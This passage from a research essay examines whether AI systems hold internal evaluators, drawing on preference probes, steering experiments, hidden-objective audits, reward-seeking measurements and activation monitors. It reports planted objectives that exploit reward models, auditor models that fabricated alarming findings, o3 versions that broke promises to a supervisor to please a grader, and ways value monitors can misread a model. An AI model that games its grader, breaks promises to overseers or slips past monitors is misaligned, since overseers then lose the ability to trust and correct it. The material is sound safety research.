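These experiments make it unlikely that compliance with a character's description explains the results. They are weaker evidence against a related explanation, that the direction marks a task as the thing to do now. Adding such a mark to the words of one task would also make the model carry out that task, whatever the model's character. Gilg and colleagues accept that they have not excluded every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out. However, the readings change in fine steps with the model's preferences when it reads tasks one at a time, which fits a score better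 than a mark. A decisive experiment would raise the reading of a losing task by too little to make it win, then check whether the probability of choosing it rises by the amount the scale predicts.

The signal may also be broader than preference. The same probe separates true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lu and colleagues (2025), who identified a "Valence-Assent Axis" in a smaller Qwen model that controls judgments of value, sentiment and truth. They also cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these affect what the model writes. A general signal of assent would cover liking a task, agreeing with a claim and being willing to continue. It could still serve as a common scale for comparing options, but a high value would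 not always indicate a desire.

### Whose preferences are they?

Gemma has the same weights when prompted to play the evil character as it does under another prompt, but its task rankings under the two prompts are nearly opposite at the extremes. It is therefore unclear what "the model's preferences" refers to.

Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. If the assistant's probe had learned only what the assistant likes, it should predict a character's preferences only as well as they resemble the assistant's own, but it did better for every character. The villain's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, but the assistant's probe, applied to activations from the villain, predicted the villain's utilities at +0.24. This prediction has the right sign but is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation.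 Steering with the assistant's vector also worked for all six characters and, on average, moved the rate at which they chose a task from about 5% to 95%.

Gemma therefore seems to represent different characters' evaluations partly in the same place, even though the evaluations differ. Each probe's errors leaned towards the character it was trained on, and not especially towards the default assistant. This counts against the idea that Gemma has a single underlying ranking that the characters merely disguise, because probes trained on different characters should then all lean towards that ranking.

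Characters do not always share a representation of preferences. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, the original probe scored −0.10 at predicting its preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist scored +0.05 at predicting the assistant's. The training may have built a partly new representation. Qwen is also much larger than Gemma, and a larger network may have room to represent its characters separately. In the much smaller Llama, by contrast, the probe transferred even to a character trained to give harmful advice, whose preferences conflicted with the original model's.

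A claim that a language model has a value ordering is incomplete unless it specifies which character the model is playing and in what context. A network trained to play Sokoban has one task and needs at most one ordering, but a language model may have a general method for representing what someone values, which it applies to whichever character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues similarly conclude that if anything in such a system has welfare, it is more likely a character than the model.

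### Liking a task and ranking its results

A model's score for a task may not reflect how it values the outcome. A person can enjoy solving crosswords without caring whether the world contains more solved crosswords, or hate filling in tax forms and still want them done. Gemma's high scores for mathematics could similarly reflect a preference for doing mathematics without a preference for its results. Its low scores for requests about bribery could mean that it ranks a world with more bribery as worse, or only that training made it avoid such requests.

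The preference vector is a good candidate for an evaluator of *actions* because it puts very different tasks on one scale, tracks changes in preference and can determine a choice. But scores for actions can have those features without any representation of the actions' outcomes, just as a chess network can assign probabilities to moves without representing the positions they lead to.

An experiment could separate preferences among tasks from preferences among outcomes by holding the outcomes fixed. Researchers could tell the model that another system will complete whichever task it leaves, so that both tasks get done whatever it picks. A model with preferences only among outcomes should then be indifferent, while a model that prefers doing mathematics should still choose the mathematics. The reverse experiment would keep the task fixed and change its outcome, for example by telling the model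 that nobody will read one of the two essays. If the preference vector scores outcomes, its score for that essay should fall.

The events in *Utility Engineering* are proper outcomes, since they describe states of the world. But the model's choice has almost no consequences, because it only answers with a letter and the chosen outcome does not happen. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such rankings carry over into action. It measured each model's ranking of outcomes, then had other models judge the quality of its writing without knowing the conditions under which it wrote. The rankings were coherent but did not lead to detectably better writing, although external cues did change the writing's quality.

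This result counts against the view that the fitted utilities are goals, because a person who strongly prefers one outcome will usually work harder for it. The models may already have worked as well as they could, or may not have believed that anything depended on their work, though the effect of the external cues makes the first explanation less likely. Training gives some further evidence that choices and open answers are linked. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its answers to open questions matched its highest utility 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% afterwards, so the link remained but was not strong at either point in this small model.

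### Sooner and later rewards

Choices between money now and more money later concern future outcomes more directly, because the model has to weigh the delay. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or another sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, on which value falls by a smaller percentage each successive month, as it tends to in people. An *exponential* curve, on which value falls by the same percentage every month, fitted them poorly.

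Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed Qwen3-32B's choices between a sum of money now and a larger sum later by altering its activations. They began with 400 questions unrelated to interest rates, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For example, a question about planning a project could continue with what the team can deliver in 30 days or with where it wants to be in ten years. They computed a direction from the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model chose between the sums, using 12 delays from an hour to ten years.

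Their measure is the *indifference multiplier*, the number of times larger the later sum must be before the model stops preferring the money now. They tested multipliers from 1 to 100 and computed

m* = 100^A,

where A is the share of that range, on a logarithmic scale, over which the model takes the money now. If it never does, m* is 1, and if it always does, m* is 100.

Without steering, m* averaged 2.67 across the delays. The strongest steering towards the short term in layer 40 raised this average to 8.34, and the strongest steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. At a delay of ten years, m* differed by a factor of more than 56 between these two conditions. The true difference may be larger, because the model steered towards the short term rejected every later sum offered. Steering along random directions of the same length produced smaller changes with no consistent sign.

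A change in discounting would make the gap grow with delay, as observed. If the yearly discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the indifference multiplier would rise 1.3-fold for a delay of one year and 12-fold for a delay of ten. But a simple bias towards the words "take it now" could produce a similar pattern, because a moderate bias would rarely change the choice when the wait is only an hour and almost any extra money is clearly worth it.

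Mráz and Shenk also note that long-term answers tend to be more abstract and strategic, and short-term ones more urgent and practical, so the direction may represent a whole style of answering. The largest vectors they added were roughly a third to two thirds as long as the activations they changed, far larger than those that worked in Gemma. They tested only one model, with its reasoning switched off. The prompt also asked what the user should choose, so the model was giving advice about someone else's money.

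The push changed how the model traded off time in general, without raising or lowering a score for either sum. Researchers could combine the two methods by applying the push only to the words that describe the later sum, as Gilg and colleagues did with tasks. If those words carry a score for the later sum, a small push should make the model accept slightly less extra money for waiting, and increasing the immediate sum by a matching amount should cancel the effect.

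## What the answer changes for oversight

People who oversee AI systems want to know what a system will do in untested situations and to be able to change it. Both are easier if the system has an internal evaluator, but an evaluator also makes some mistakes more dangerous.

In the corridor with two exits, an overseer who found the numbers an evaluator stores for the exits could predict the agent's choice, even from cells where nobody has watched it. The overseer could also correct a mistaken number with a single edit. But an uncorrected number can also send the agent to the wrong exit in longer corridors it has never seen, whereas a mistake in a stored policy might affect only one cell.

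Few real systems fit either description. The Go program KataGo chooses moves by their scores and its objective is known, but a learned shortcut produces the scores. Its failures have been hard to list because attackers kept finding new versions of the ring of stones that its developers had trained it to handle. An agent can also competently pursue a wrong goal without an evaluator. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, for example, may just have learned to move right.

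### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed the most direct use of an internal evaluator. He argues that with good enough tools for reading networks, engineers could align an AI by giving its internal search a new objective. They would find the search process and the AI's own concept of what they want it to aim at, such as the user's intention, then make that concept the search's objective.

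This would remove the *inner alignment* problem, the risk that a trained system pursues a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. It would leave the *outer alignment* problem of choosing a good objective.

The proposal assumes that the AI's concepts correspond to those people use, which Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also assumes that the AI has a search process that accepts different goals, as a route planner accepts different destinations. Wentworth grants that either assumption could be false, but adds that a system without such a search might be less dangerous anyway. He also thinks the method is too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He expects that engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before it had fully formed.

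A later post, *the pointer resolution problem*, questions the first assumption. A network might have concepts for the things people care about, but those concepts could be too fuzzy to serve as a target.

Most of the objections in the comments on Wentworth's post concern the search. One commenter argued that search takes more compute than heuristics, so training will favour heuristics. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in proposing them. If engineers changed only the final comparison, the model would pick the best of the plans it had proposed for the old objective.

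Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish. Its search procedure would work for any goal, but the shortcuts that make it fast are specific to winning. If the goal were instead to collect as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless, and finding equally good shortcuts for collecting pawns would probably take a new learning process.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a rough guide to any destination. He also pointed out that people take on new goals all the time. One colleague's work had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, handling neighbours' complaints and shipping books abroad. But he accepted that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act on habit.

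The two sides came closer when Wentworth explained that a system might use its search repeatedly to solve smaller problems, and that engineers would need to retarget only the outermost search. His main critic found this design plausible but still expected search to play a small part in real systems. The critic also preferred methods that, unlike retargeting, still work when researchers can read a network only partially. In *debate*, for instance, where AI systems argue against each other, one system could point to a few suspicious activations in its opponent.

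The results in earlier sections give the proposal mixed support. In the maze network, editing a single activation sent the mouse to a false cheese location, which is retargeting on a very small scale. But the edit changed only where the mouse went, and nobody has found where the network stores what makes cheese worth reaching. In the Sokoban network, the aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in the weights that start and stop routes, so there is no obvious place to insert another aim. In Gemma, adding the preference vector to a task determined the choice, yet erasing it left nearly all choices unchanged. An edit can therefore override a network's usual way of choosing without replacing it, which is not enough for retargeting.

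### How much internal planning matters

Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, argued that planning is worth looking for because it is the most likely source of existential risk "without human intervention", though he did not think it accounted for most of the total risk. If an AI plans for long-term goals that nobody understands, it may try to seize resources, because resources help with almost any goal. He expected to find candidate plans inside networks, each with an evaluation of how well it served the objective, and hoped that probes could detect both.

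Garriga-Alonso was then starting the work on Sokoban. That work has since found the candidate plans, but the strengths attached to them seem to measure how soon and how firmly a route connects, so it has not yet found the evaluations he expected.

Erik Jenner, who led the study of look-ahead in Leela, considers its results only mildly useful for AI safety. The arguments for worrying about learned search mostly involve an objective that the network represents explicitly and compactly, and retargeting the search requires one too. Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to have such an objective. Leela could search using many chess-specific rules without representing the aim of winning. He also doubts that a vague, high-level understanding of a network helps much with safety, since probes may find the relevant parts without it.

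These views are compatible. Garriga-Alonso describes what would be dangerous if it existed, and Jenner describes how little the chess results show about whether it exists. They could conflict over what to study next. If dangerous planning needs an explicit objective, researchers can learn little about it from evidence of look-ahead in a game and would do better to study systems whose objective they already know.

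### Looking for an objective that somebody planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model and asked other researchers to find it. They first trained the model on documents describing errors in *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just the specific exploits it was trained on.

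Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three of them found the objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to draw out unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. Interpretability helped to connect an odd answer with its cause, because some features active during the answer also responded to the documents about reward models. But these teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the contest doesn't show what they could have achieved from activations alone. The features also only indicated that reward models were relevant to the answer. The auditors worked out the objective from that, and no team had to find a score that the model gave to an outcome.

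AI systems now do some of this auditing. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models that had hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. In early versions, when the reward depended on how concerning the findings were or on detecting the planted behaviour, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

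Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included some targets with nothing planted. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely accused a harmless model. It also worked on models whose behaviours came from training instead of instructions. Still, a planted behaviour is probably easier to find than one that nobody intended, because the people who planted it can check the answer.

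### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what models believe about the grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that such beliefs guide its behaviour.

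The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that present what the grader rewards as established fact. Telling the model this in a prompt would not work well, because the model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents never show an AI acting on the belief, so the model can't just copy the behaviour.

In early trials, the documents described one party's wishes. If a model read that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, it might conclude that users like them too, and then use them to please users. So the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature f and the developers prefer its opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers with the feature, the measure is

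gap = logit R(grader wants f, developers do not) − logit R(developers want f, grader does not),

where logit R is the log odds of R. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the version trained to please users favoured them over the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already tended to favour the grader.

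They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to make trivial choices about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

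In a higher-stakes experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the larger change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. That belief made the model behave much better, but for a reason that would disappear if its beliefs about the grader changed. A test about falsifying reports gave a similar result.

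The experiment resembles outcome devaluation in rats. The documents change the reward the model expects from an action without giving it any practice at the task, so a purely stored habit of finishing tasks should be unaffected. The late version's choice did change, so stored habit cannot fully explain it. But a learned rule such as "work out what the grader wants and do it" would produce the same results without the model scoring two outcomes and comparing them.

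As with the rats, a weak response could also mean that the manipulation failed. In some tasks, the models seldom recalled the documents. The early version might have learned them less well than the late one, although Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the trend.

The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

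### Why training might favour reward-seeking

The *Price equation*, from evolutionary biology, describes how a trait spreads through a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models, treating a model's possible answers as the population. If answers pass on the trait unchanged, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how strongly training reinforces the answer. A bar marks an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to receive more reinforcement.

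Suppose 30% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and w is 0.8 for those answers and 0.6 for the rest. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042 and the average w is 0.66, so the share of answers that involve reasoning about the grader rises by about 6 points, to 36%.

The equation requires only a correlation. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking* rewarded actions according to their quality and gave some of them a trait correlated with quality. The reward function stayed the same, but the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A habit of thinking about graders could likewise spread because good answers happen to contain it, even if it does not improve them.

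Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

More varied training environments favor strategies that work everywhere over shortcuts that work in only a few. Suppose training consists of 1,000 problems, split evenly among different kinds of environment. A shortcut that works in only one kind helps on 100 problems if there are 10 kinds, but on only one problem if there are 1,000 kinds. A strategy that works everywhere helps on all 1,000 problems in both cases. *Physics of RL* also finds, in a separate toy model, that enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant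 even if it is very rare at first. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

This complicates the usual remedy for a wrongly learned goal. Putting the coin in random places taught the CoinRun agent to pursue it, because heading for the wall then earned less reward. A reward-seeking model gets no less reward in more varied environments, provided that it judges each grader correctly. More variety can therefore remove many narrow mistakes while favouring a broad one. It might also move a model closer to having a single objective, which overseers could look for and perhaps edit. There is some evidence that a model's representation of the grader matters. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, where steering against such a representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

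### Monitors that read values

Developers already use monitors that read activations. According to Højmark and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Besides detecting what the model is representing, a monitor for values would also detect how highly the model rates an option. It could, for instance, raise an alarm when the model rates a harmful action highly.

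Interpreting such a reading depends on which character the model is playing, because in Gemma the direction that marks tasks the default assistant likes can also mark tasks an evil character likes. A high reading for a harmful request would still be a useful warning, whichever character produced it. But a low reading would not mean the request was harmless, and a threshold chosen for the default assistant might be wrong for another character. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks only shrank when the character changed, so developers would also have to calibrate the monitor separately for each model.

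The layer a monitor reads also matters. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranks first in a middle layer, but later layers replace it. If a language model treated a harmful plan the same way, a monitor in the middle layers would flag a plan the model was not going to carry out. It could also find a safe option ranked first before later layers replaced it with another. Developers can measure how often this happens by comparing readings from each layer with the model's choices, ideally on tasks unlike those they used to build the monitor.
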